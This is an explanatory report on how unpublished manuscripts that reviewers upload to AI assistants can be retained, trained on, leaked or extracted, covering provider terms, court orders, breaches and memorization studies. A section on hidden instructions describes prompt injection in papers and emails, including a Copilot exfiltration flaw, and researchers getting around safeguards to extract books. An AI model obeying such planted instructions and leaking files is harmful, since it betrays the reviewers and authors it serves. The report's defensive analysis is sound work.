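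Safety systems are harder to avoid, since both companies run automated classifiers to detect dangerous or forbidden uses. On both commercial and consumer accounts, Anthropic may keep the prompts and answers from flagged Claude chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. On consumer accounts, it may also use flagged chats to train models for its safety team, whatever the user's training setting. Such models may never answer members of the public, so the content is unlikely to reach a competitor this way.

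A manuscript on virus transmission or a new software exploit is probably more likely to trigger these flags than one on medieval tax records, because Anthropic has added safeguards to its strongest public models mainly for biology and computer security. Virologists and security researchers also have some of the strongest reasons to keep unpublished results secret.

OpenAI says authorised employees and contractors may also look at content from consumer accounts to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or to improve models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. OpenAI limits access to people who need it and logs each instance, but it also asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", a description that fits an unpublished manuscript.

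Legal obligations override most deletion promises. Both companies reserve the right to keep data when the law requires it, and in 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The reviewer has no control over this, and the authors would probably never learn of it.

An assistant may pass part of a prompt to a connected tool, such as a search engine or reference manager, and that service's terms then apply to the text instead of the assistant provider's. OpenAI warns API users that this happens with MCP servers, outside programs that a model can call through a common standard. Anthropic does not train on raw files that Claude fetches from a connected service such as Google Drive, but it may train on material that the user copies from those files into the chat. A reviewer who wants to keep a submission with one company has to disconnect these tools before uploading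 it.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is the strongest promise a provider makes about keeping copies of prompts and answers. OpenAI normally logs API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but it leaves out the content of customers who have this arrangement. Customers must apply for it and meet additional requirements. No ChatGPT setting gives an individual reviewer the same protection.

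Some features of OpenAI's API store data even for customers with zero data retention. Uploaded files and the searchable indexes that software builds from long documents stay until the customer deletes them. A tool that lets reviewers ask questions about a PDF may well use both, so its maker can truthfully advertise zero data retention while OpenAI keeps copies of the paper. The model's servers may also cache, for up to 24 hours, encrypted numbers computed from the prompt. If OpenAI's scanner detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, the company keeps that image for manual review. Medical photographs in a paper could conceivably trigger the scanner, but a detection in a scientific paper would almost always be a false alarm.

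OpenAI can also suspend the arrangement for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It notifies the customer in writing beforehand, and may then store and read content that its classifiers flag.

Anthropic's zero data retention arrangement covers eligible parts of its API, as well as its coding tool, Claude Code, when organisations use that tool under certain plans. It does not cover the ordinary chat window in a university's Claude workspace. Even under this arrangement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, though these reveal much less than the text would.

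In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering the arrangement for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days so that it can look for misuse across many requests, such as an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. A provider could not detect this pattern if it discarded each prompt after answering it. By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, and a small group of approved reviewers can open it only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. The rule also applies when customers reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Google's cloud and Amazon's Bedrock service hold the retained data themselves, so the company that stores the paper may not be the one that built the model.

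Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models designated in November, still sets a default retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5.2. Business customers had objected to the data retention requirement, and Willing (2026) reported on 2 September that the company was backing away from it, but the headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstated the change. Eligible customers can have zero data retention for their own internal business applications, but only for a limited time, and Anthropic may withdraw the option. It plans to replace this arrangement with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

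A university that had negotiated zero data retention in 2025 could therefore have found in mid-2026 that the best model was not available on those terms. Older models stayed under the old agreements, so Anthropic did not break its promise. But a journal that told reviewers to use "Claude under our university's zero-retention contract" would have needed to revise its advice within months. A reviewer who switched to the newest model might have seen no difference on the screen.

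### Who can check

Reviewers can confirm that training is turned off in their account settings, but they cannot see what the provider then does with their prompts. Authors cannot check either of these. A venue that requires reviewers to use an account with training disabled must trust them to comply, as it does when it bans AI altogether.

Anthropic records each time an employee opens the data it retains for its most capable models, in a log that the employee cannot alter. Eligible large customers can obtain access logs and hold their own encryption keys. These measures would help a university detect an Anthropic employee reading its prompts, but would not show whether a particular paper had entered a training set. The university would also have little reason to examine the logs on behalf of authors at other institutions.

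Outside auditors test a provider's internal controls. The most common report for software companies is SOC 2, for which an accounting firm examines controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers how the controls are designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For this, the auditor checks samples of records, for example to see whether managers approved staff access or whether departing employees' passwords were disabled. Every SOC 2 report must cover security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional, so a report may include little about the deletion of customers' data.

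Certification to ISO 27001, an international standard, shows that an organisation has a system for managing information security, but not that any given promise to customers is true. In both kinds of assessment, the company defines the scope, which may include its business products but not its consumer ones. Neither normally involves searching training data for a customer's documents. An auditor's opinion covers a past period, and the company can change its terms afterwards.

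Courts and regulators have stronger powers. A university can sue over a broken contract and demand internal records, and US regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers about privacy. European data-protection authorities can inspect a company, but they deal with personal data, which an unpublished method is not. All of them need a reason to investigate, and they would rarely have one if a company quietly mishandled a manuscript.

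Providers still have a commercial incentive to keep their promises, because training on business customers' data would risk a very large source of revenue for text that is a tiny fraction of what they already have. This incentive probably protects authors better than the certificates do. It is weaker for personal accounts, where the terms already let the companies train on most of what they receive.

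### Three reviewers and ICML's definition

ICML's 2026 policy comes close to what Mollick proposed. On papers where it allowed reviewers to use AI, they could upload the submission to tools that met its definition of "privacy-compliant", which the organisers called "an oversimplification". *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reproduces the definition, which is fairly precise in ruling out training on logged data. It also requires tools to "place limits on data retention" but sets no maximum, so limits of 30 days and five years would both satisfy it.

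OpenAI may train on a paper that a reviewer uploads to a free ChatGPT account with the default settings, so that account does not meet ICML's requirement. If the reviewer turns off training before uploading, the paper has the same protection as it would in a paid account with the same setting. ICML's examples mention only consumer "subscriptions", but paying for the account makes no difference here.

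ICML expressly accepts Claude Pro accounts with training switched off. However, the limit on retention starts to run only when the reviewer deletes the chat, and many people never do that. If the reviewer presses the thumbs-up button, Anthropic may keep the conversation for five years and train on it, which can make the tool non-compliant. ICML could have closed most of this gap by telling reviewers to use a temporary or incognito chat, avoid the feedback buttons and disconnect outside services.

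A third reviewer uses ChatGPT Edu under a university's licence. OpenAI does not train on the paper unless the university has opted in, so the protection does not depend on the reviewer remembering to change a personal setting. The university may also have set a retention period, and it can enforce its contract with OpenAI. This account best fits Mollick's argument, though OpenAI still holds a copy for as long as the university's settings allow.

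Other rules would treat the same three reviewers differently. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, warn against the standard web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and want reviewers to use local models, secure enterprise services or providers with explicit zero-retention agreements. They would accept the university licence and probably reject the Claude Pro account. The *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, which asks whether a system shares manuscripts or trains on them, might accept both accounts. *Operations Research* is the strictest if its rule is the one Lan Wang described on the panel that Yan and colleagues report, which bans systems that retain data or train on it. Read literally, that rule excludes all three reviewers, because even the university's account stores the chat.

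## How stored copies can reach other people

Outsiders have obtained stored chats in several ways. Deleting the chat protects a submission against some of them and does nothing against others.

### Court orders

In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for training its models on their articles, and they wanted to search users' chats for evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. If a reviewer uploaded a paper to a personal account that June and deleted the chat the same evening, OpenAI still had to store the chat in a separate archive that only a small legal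 and security team could open.

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required the company to keep the data it had already set aside. In October 2025 it was still storing some chats from April to September 2025, although it no longer had to keep any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

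The publishers also asked for the chats themselves. They first wanted 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the dispute then narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those. Judge Wang rejected this and ordered the company to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order were enough to safeguard users, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied.

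In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Four months later the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and had redacted the 20 million logs until they were "unusable" (The New York Times, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI disputes the allegations. As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on the main question of whether training on the articles was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

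A submission is unlikely to reach a rival this way. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample of 20 million contained fewer than one in 500, and the people allowed to read it were looking for news articles. If a manuscript was in the sample, though, removing names would have protected the reviewer's identity better than the research. Other providers face similar demands, and Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in a case of its own. Deleting a chat helps only if the provider erases it before a court order arrives.

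### Breaches at providers and their suppliers

In November 2026 Notion, which makes an application for notes and shared documents, told some customers that criminals had stolen transcripts of their chats with its AI assistant. The criminals had attacked Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, rather than Notion itself. Notion used Fireworks to sort chat transcripts for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI.

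The attackers reached Fireworks through a cloud company that hosted some of its development machines. They breached the cloud company on 23 October and used it to reach the machines a day later, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline. Fireworks first reported on 2 November that the attackers had seen a small set of data, which turned out to contain only synthetic test chats. Notion deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks on 4 November, eleven days after the attackers got in. On 8 November, Notion learned that the attackers also had real transcripts.

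*Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing Notion's help page, that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep this data, but Notion discovered during its investigation that some had been stored there all along. The chief executive of Fireworks has since said that its account-wide zero data retention setting is off by default and does not erase batch files that customers uploaded earlier (EconoTimes, *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place*, 2026). This may or may not explain why Notion's data was kept. Notion's own zero-retention promise to its Enterprise customers covered only requests to model providers, and did not cover Insights, for which Notion itself had to store the chats.

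The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For most of these, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. The missing labels would protect a reviewer who had pasted in part of a manuscript, but they would protect the authors less, since the text would still contain the idea and perhaps the title. Fireworks links the attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models, so the thieves may have had no interest in the transcripts.

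Other companies have exposed chats without any attack, by leaving a database open to the internet. In January 2026 an independent researcher found such a database at Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that claims more than 50 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The researcher had access to 300 million messages from over 25 million people. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) explains that the app passes chats to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reviewer who used the app could therefore have studied OpenAI's privacy settings carefully and still left the paper in a database that OpenAI did not run.

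A similar service, 302.ai, exposed 17.6 million files in October 2026, including private chats and business documents (Abdullahi, 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), though nobody confirmed malicious access. The largest model companies have fared better in these cases. Attackers who breached Mixpanel, an analytics supplier to OpenAI, in November 2025 obtained account details such as names and email addresses but not chats, and OpenAI said they had not entered its own infrastructure.

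A breach can expose prompts sent through a personal account, a university's licence or a reviewing tool built on an API, and each extra company that handles a prompt adds a place where a breach can happen. Deleting a chat helps if every company that holds a copy erases it before a breach, but a reviewer can usually delete only the copy they can see.

### Shared links

Most AI assistants let users create a link that opens a copy of a chat. A reviewer might send one to a co-reviewer to show how the assistant reached a criticism. If the chat quotes the manuscript, anyone with the link can read the quotation.

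Search engines have made some of these pages easier to find. In 2025 ChatGPT offered users a checkbox that made a shared chat discoverable by search engines, and thousands of chats turned up in Google results, some with details that users plainly thought were private. OpenAI removed the option at the end of July. A few weeks later Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 chats with Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose share button had published them without a clear warning. In *Chatbot Confessions*, a large-scale study of the private data in shared chats, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) call the risks "unprecedented".

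NIH's review materials ended up in Google's index by much the same accident before 2009. Shared links are also one of the few ways a competitor could find a submission just by searching for its topic. Deleting the link keeps new visitors out but does not remove copies that search engines, archives or other people have already made. Institutional accounts are less risky where administrators limit shared links to members of the organisation.

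Opening someone else's shared link can also expose a reviewer's own chats. In October 2026 security researchers at Parameter Labs found a flaw that let attackers use a shared chat to steal the private conversations of anyone who opened it while logged in to ChatGPT, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). They reported it on 18 October and OpenAI fixed it by 26 October. The researchers tested the attack only on their own accounts, so their tests do not show whether anyone else had found the flaw first. Deleting old chats beforehand would have left less for an attacker to steal.

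### Browser extensions

A browser extension can read a prompt before the browser encrypts it. SC Media reported, citing the work of AI specialist Lee Dryburgh, that some free extensions, including ad blockers and VPN tools, copy every question and answer a user exchanges with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. The copies go into a searchable database that customers pay to access.

Dryburgh ran 205 searches on one such commercial platform and retrieved about 490 different prompts, from at least 435 users, on sensitive subjects such as health and immigration status. The database replaced users' names with codes but kept their conversations in full. The search was modest, so these figures are a poor guide to how many chats the database holds. In December 2025 the security firm Koi had reported that a group of extensions with about 8 million users was collecting AI chats in this way.

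A customer who can search the copied chats for a medical condition can presumably also search them for a protein or a theorem, so this route is more worrying for unpublished research than one would expect from its modest numbers. The extension copies whatever staff type into a chat page regardless of the kind of account, even if their university has a strict contract with OpenAI and zero data retention on its API. Deleting the chat does not remove the copy, which another company already has. Using a browser without extensions helps, as does using one in which the university decides which extensions staff can install.

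### Staff and contractors

A provider's employees and contractors who are allowed to read chats could also leak them. In 2019 a Google contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT more than a thousand recordings from Google's voice assistant. Google confirmed the leak. The contractor wanted to show the public that people were listening, and had no commercial use for the recordings.

That case predates the current assistants, and a leak of a thousand items is small compared with the exposures above. A more likely harm is that a contractor who works in the same field as the authors reads something useful. Only the provider's access log would record it. Fewer people may read chats on institutional accounts, and the contract limits their reasons for doing so. Deleting a chat helps only if nobody has already selected it for human review. Google, for example, kept consumer Gemini chats that its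 staff had sampled, even after users deleted them.

### Instructions hidden in a document

An assistant that can open a reviewer's email, files or web browser may send a submission out itself. The model receives the reviewer's question and the paper's text as one sequence of tokens, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from material to analyse. Someone can therefore sometimes steer an assistant by writing instructions into a document it reads, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

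Some authors have tried to influence reviewers' AI assistants by hiding instructions in their papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found such instructions in 17 preprints from 14 institutions. They were invisible to an ordinary reader, and most asked for a favourable review. A conference has since used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who upload papers to AI assistants.

Studies of prompt injection in peer review have mostly measured its effect on the verdict. In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Ye and colleagues hid text in manuscripts and raised a language model's average rating from about 5.3 to about 8 out of 10. Developers have since trained their models to resist such instructions, so the effect on a current assistant may be much smaller. A higher score does not show that the assistant would send out a file. To do that, it needs access to something private and a way to transmit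 it, and an assistant that only displays its answer in a chat window may have neither.

Researchers have shown that the more harmful attack works outside peer review. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for organisations. One email could make Copilot pass on information from the recipient's messages and files without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

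Instructions hidden in a submitted paper could make the reviewer's assistant leak the reviewer's name, the draft report or a rival's submission in the same folder, and the paper's authors might gain a lot from any of these. Instructions on a web page that the assistant opens to check a reference could make it leak the paper under review. Zero data retention and deletion don't prevent either attack, because neither depends on the provider storing anything. A local model is also exposed if its software can reach the web or the reviewer's email. The reviewer can remove most of the risk by giving the assistant only the paper under review and no connected tools.

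### Leaks without AI

Submissions also leak from the systems that venues run themselves. Kohler (2026) disclosed in *Security notice 202601* that on 16 January 2026 an attacker downloaded PDFs and attachments for about 500 papers submitted to CCS 2026, a computer-security conference. The conference managed submissions and reviews through the website HotCRP, where a programming error from October 2025 let any author download other authors' files, though not choose a particular paper. The attacker could not see who had written the papers or who would review them.

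The organisers told the affected authors the same day. They also kept a timestamped copy of the stolen files, and ACM CCS (2026) invited authors to get in touch if they believed someone had taken their ideas. An author whose manuscript leaked from a reviewer's chat log would have no such record.

A larger leak, in November 2025, exposed people's identities rather than papers. A bug in OpenReview, the platform that ICLR and many other machine-learning conferences use, revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviewers for a group of papers. According to ICLR, someone collected these names for more than 10,000 of its submissions, 45% of the total, and circulated them online. Outsiders then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and one person posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. ICLR reset review scores to what they were before the discussion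 period and gave every paper a new area chair. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on its own reviews as very minor, because reviewers had finished nearly all of them.

These two leaks are a fair baseline for judging how much an AI assistant adds to the risk. A submission is already on the venue's server, in several reviewers' inboxes and on their laptops before any of them uses an AI assistant. Uploading it gives the text to at least one more organisation, often one with much better security than a conference website maintained by a few academics. However, the venue doesn't control that organisation's systems and cannot search them after a breach.

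None of the AI cases above is a documented leak of a submission through a reviewer's assistant. That is weak evidence that no such leak has happened, because few people could notice one. A company that exposes chats notifies the account holder, as Notion did, and a reviewer who broke the rules by uploading a paper has good reason not to tell the editor. Authors can rarely trace a leak. HotCRP's operator, by contrast, knew which files the attacker had taken and which conference they belonged to.

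Even a venue's own leak can go unnoticed for a while. The OpenReview bug was three weeks old when someone scraped the ICLR data, and ICLR received reports that people may have exploited it as early as 11 November, sixteen days before the organisers heard of it. The organisers learned of the circulating dataset within two hours of learning about the bug. If a large collection of recognisable submissions had leaked from an AI provider onto the open web, somebody in the affected fields would probably have spoken up by now, but a single manuscript that reached one competitor could easily have escaped notice.

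## Whether a model can reproduce a submission it was trained on

Deleting a chat does not change a model that the provider has already trained on it. A stranger might still obtain part of a submission from that chat by prompting the assistant, without access to the provider's logs or the reviewer's account. This can happen only if the model has memorized the submission's wording and the stranger's prompt elicits it.

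### Memorization and extraction

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular passage. If p is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the passage, the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | p; θ) = P(y₁ | p; θ) × P(y₂ | p, y₁; θ) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)

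This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90% will write the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Even 0.5% is high for a passage of that length, because ordinary prose contains many words that no reader could predict with 90% confidence.

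A model has memorized a training text if its weights encode that particular text. The evidence for this is an unusually high probability of producing it. Extraction means getting memorized text out by prompting, and some memorized texts have not come out under any prompt that researchers have tried. The weights do not contain the text as a file that someone could open. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that even a model's developers usually cannot tell which weights hold which text, so researchers mostly study memorization through the model's output.

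In the standard test, researchers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. In the simplest version, the software always selects the most probable token, so each prompt gives a single yes-or-no result. A newer version uses the formula above to calculate the probability of the true continuation, and usually counts 0.1% or more as a success. This requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

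Exact matching misses copies with small changes, which would be just as useful to a competitor. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counted continuations that differed from the original by a few tokens. Including these raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public.

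All these tests assume that the attacker already has the 50 tokens, about 37 words, that come before the passage. A competitor looking for an unpublished manuscript normally does not have them, though a novelist checking whether a model has memorized her own book does. Recall depends heavily on these words. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained a model to fill gaps in documents. When they replaced the true text before a gap with text from another book, the model could recall almost nothing of the missing passage. Replacing the text after the gap reduced recall less.

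Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found something similar with invented biographies they had added to their own models' training data. When a prompt contained most of a person's biography, their strongest model nearly always supplied the missing detail if the biography had appeared 16 times in its training data. The success rate was considerably lower when the prompt gave only the name.

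A fellow reviewer or a former colleague of the authors might know enough of a submission to write such a prompt. Other competitors would have to start from the topic. They could also enter the right words by accident, for example if their own draft opened with the same sentence as the submission. Lemley and Cooper call unintended reproduction of training text "regurgitation", to distinguish it from deliberate extraction, and note that researchers have rarely measured how often it occurs.

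### Memory or a good guess

Capable models can finish sentences that were not in their training data, particularly stock phrases such as "there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups", so an assistant that completes an author's unpublished sentence was not necessarily trained on her paper. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) separates memorization from guessing by running the same test on similar text written after the model's training cutoff, which the model cannot have memorized.

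Researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. When the target was only 10 tokens (seven or eight words), the model reproduced it exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so guessing alone would produce about 24% of the apparent extractions. When the target was 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for unseen ones, and the latter came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. An exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorization when it is long, but not when it is only 10 tokens.

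The comparison also gives a formal test. The researchers score a suspect passage s and N unseen passages, then calculate

p(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 unseen passages scores as high as the suspect one, p is 1/100. Researchers who claim memorization on this basis have a 1% chance of being wrong when the model never saw the passage. The unseen passages have to resemble the suspect one in source, format and length. An author could use her other unpublished work, if nobody has ever given it to an assistant.

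The same paper shows that a model can memorize a text that no one can extract from it. The researchers paired books that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same writers. They removed passages in which the later books quoted older works, such as Poe's "The Raven", and recorded the highest probability the model gave to any remaining passage. This maximum ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ across the pairs. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because it gave those passages higher probabilities than any remaining passage in the later book.

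A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ will never appear in practice. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻²¹)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could expect to recover 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. For secrecy, what can be recovered within a budget matters more than the 68.5%. A researcher must already have a passage to calculate that its probability is 10⁻²¹, so the calculation can confirm to someone who holds a text that it was in the training data, but cannot reveal the text to anyone else.

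### Famous books

The most striking extractions are of books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 to see whether they would reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short piece of its opening. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the book nearly word for word, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The researchers sometimes had to get around the companies' safeguards. Each figure comes from one run and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies.

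These results show that a model can keep more than general patterns from its training data, and that a commercial service cannot always stop it from reciting. But they vary a lot between books and are a poor guide to what would happen to a submission. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and in most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. Cooper and colleagues studied 200 books and 14 open models, and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either whole or in part. Lemley and Cooper describe a failed attempt to extract Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which Meta is known to have used in training. Given the first few sentences, the model wrote a different story in much the same style, with some of the right character names.

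Fame probably explains much of the difference. The web has many copies of *Harry Potter*, and people have quoted long passages from it, so a large model's training data may contain its best-known pages hundreds of times. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used the number of ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers, as a rough measure of how often copies of a book appear online. Across 32 books in English, they tended to recover more of the books with more ratings from Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.5. They recovered almost none of *Science and Medieval Thought*, which had no ratings, though the model's training data may not have included it.

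Ma and colleagues also compared a model with the version of it that Meta had tuned to follow instructions and chat. The tuned version reproduced almost nothing of any of the nine books they tried. After they trained it further on passages from other books, much of the recall returned, so the tuning had mostly hidden the memorized text rather than removed it. Ordinary commercial assistants are also tuned and usually have filters, so a competitor would find it harder to extract text from them than tests on untuned open models suggest.

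### How many copies it takes

A submission might enter the training data once. Researchers have to control the training data themselves to measure how the number of copies of a text affects a model's ability to reproduce it. This is expensive, so they use smaller models than the commercial ones.

For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues added passages, biographies, dialogues and test questions to a large English training set. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For passages from recent Wikipedia articles, exact recall began to differ from that of unseen passages only at 16 copies. The probability that the model gave to the passage, a more sensitive measure, had already shifted at 4 copies in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens.

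Memorization also depended on the size of the training set and the size of the model. Training on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion weakened memorization of nearly every kind of text, because each inserted text was a smaller share of the data. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. Larger models memorized text at fewer copies than smaller ones. Commercial models are larger and train on more data, which have opposite effects on memorization, so nobody can apply the threshold of 16 copies to a current commercial model.

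Von Arx and Dieudonné trained models with 3 billion weights on about 103 billion tokens, showing them excerpts from old books between 1 and 128 times. They tested ten passages from each excerpt. With ordinary training, the model gave the true next 32 tokens a probability of at least 0.1% in 3,279 of roughly 337,000 tests, about 1%. Most of the excerpts recalled this way had appeared several times or more, and the model rarely recalled those that had appeared less often. The beginning of an excerpt was much easier to recover than a passage from the middle.

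A model can retain traces of a text that appeared only once in its training data. Wei and colleagues found that a single appearance of a test question raised a model's score on three of the question sets they inserted. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on rarity to protect a submission. It reports that memorization gets faster as models grow and that large models can memorize a sequence after a single presentation. Training a model to memorize random sequences also made it quicker to memorize new ones. But a model may later lose a sequence it has memorized. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not recall them, even those that had appeared many times.

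A submission may also appear in the training data more than once. A paper sent to three venues with three reviewers each has nine chances to end up in a chat, in slightly different versions, and its authors may have used the same assistant to polish it. Developers commonly remove duplicates before training, which would reduce the repetition, though two versions of a paper that differ by many edits might both get through.

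### Text that arrives late in training

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the longest, uses trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good replies, and in reinforcement learning it produces answers and the training rewards the better ones. A provider could use chats at any of these stages, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms do not commit them to a particular one.

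A text that a model sees late in training should be easier to extract, because less training follows that could overwrite it. Wei and colleagues found this in pretraining the Hubble models, where texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes the same tendency. It adds that text memorized in fine-tuning usually survives the reinforcement learning that follows, but reports little evidence that models memorize the reinforcement-learning data.

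Supervised fine-tuning has a feature that may protect uploaded papers. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study by OpenAI researchers, set out the quantity that this training reduces:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the user's message with any system instructions, and y is the assistant's reply. The sum runs only over the tokens of the reply, so the model is not trained to predict the message. A paper in x can therefore affect the weights only by helping to predict the reply.

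To test what this means for secrets, the researchers added invented four-digit codes to the training examples. The reply always contained the code, while the message showed it in some examples and had it blacked out in others. After training, they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had trained with the code visible in the message, it had learned to copy the code instead of storing it. The right code typically ranked below about 4,350th even after 64 appearances, close to what guessing would give. When the model had trained with the code blacked out, the right code typically ranked first after 16 appearances.

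A reviewer's PDF is part of the message, so a reply that quotes it is like the case where the code was visible in the message. If the provider trains only on replies, the model should memorize little of the paper's wording. A reply that summarizes the paper is harder to classify. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put the code in the message in binary, so that the model had to convert it, memorization fell between the two extremes. A summary restates the paper rather than copying it, so it may fall there too. None of this protection applies if the provider trains on whole conversations, including what the user typed or uploaded.

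The experiments also showed that text seen late in training is not always riskier. When the training program changed the weights by steps of constant size, codes that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training typically ranked about 780th, and codes in the last fifth ranked first. When the steps shrank towards the end, as they do in many training runs, the early codes ranked about 23rd and the late ones about 4,000th. An outsider who does not know the provider's settings can't tell which case applies.

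*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared passages that models memorized in fine-tuning with passages they had learned in a similar way but did not memorize. In nearly every collection, including one of real chat logs, the memorized passages shared far more short word sequences with the rest of the data. For one group of mathematical web pages, the median overlap was about 4,700 for memorized passages and 35 for the others. An unpublished result should overlap with little else, while a paper's ethics statement or its description of a standard dataset will overlap with a great deal, so a model may be less likely to memorize the result.

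Some evidence suggests that models reproduce more of their training data than text matching shows. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) prompted open models with only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat. The models then wrote user questions and answers, many of them very close to examples from their fine-tuning data. Comparing the spelling of 100,000 such outputs from OLMo 2 13B with its training examples found almost no matches, while comparing their meaning found at least ten times as many. In one case that exact matching would have missed, the model wrote out a known arithmetic question with the right answer and a worked solution, and changed only the wrong options.

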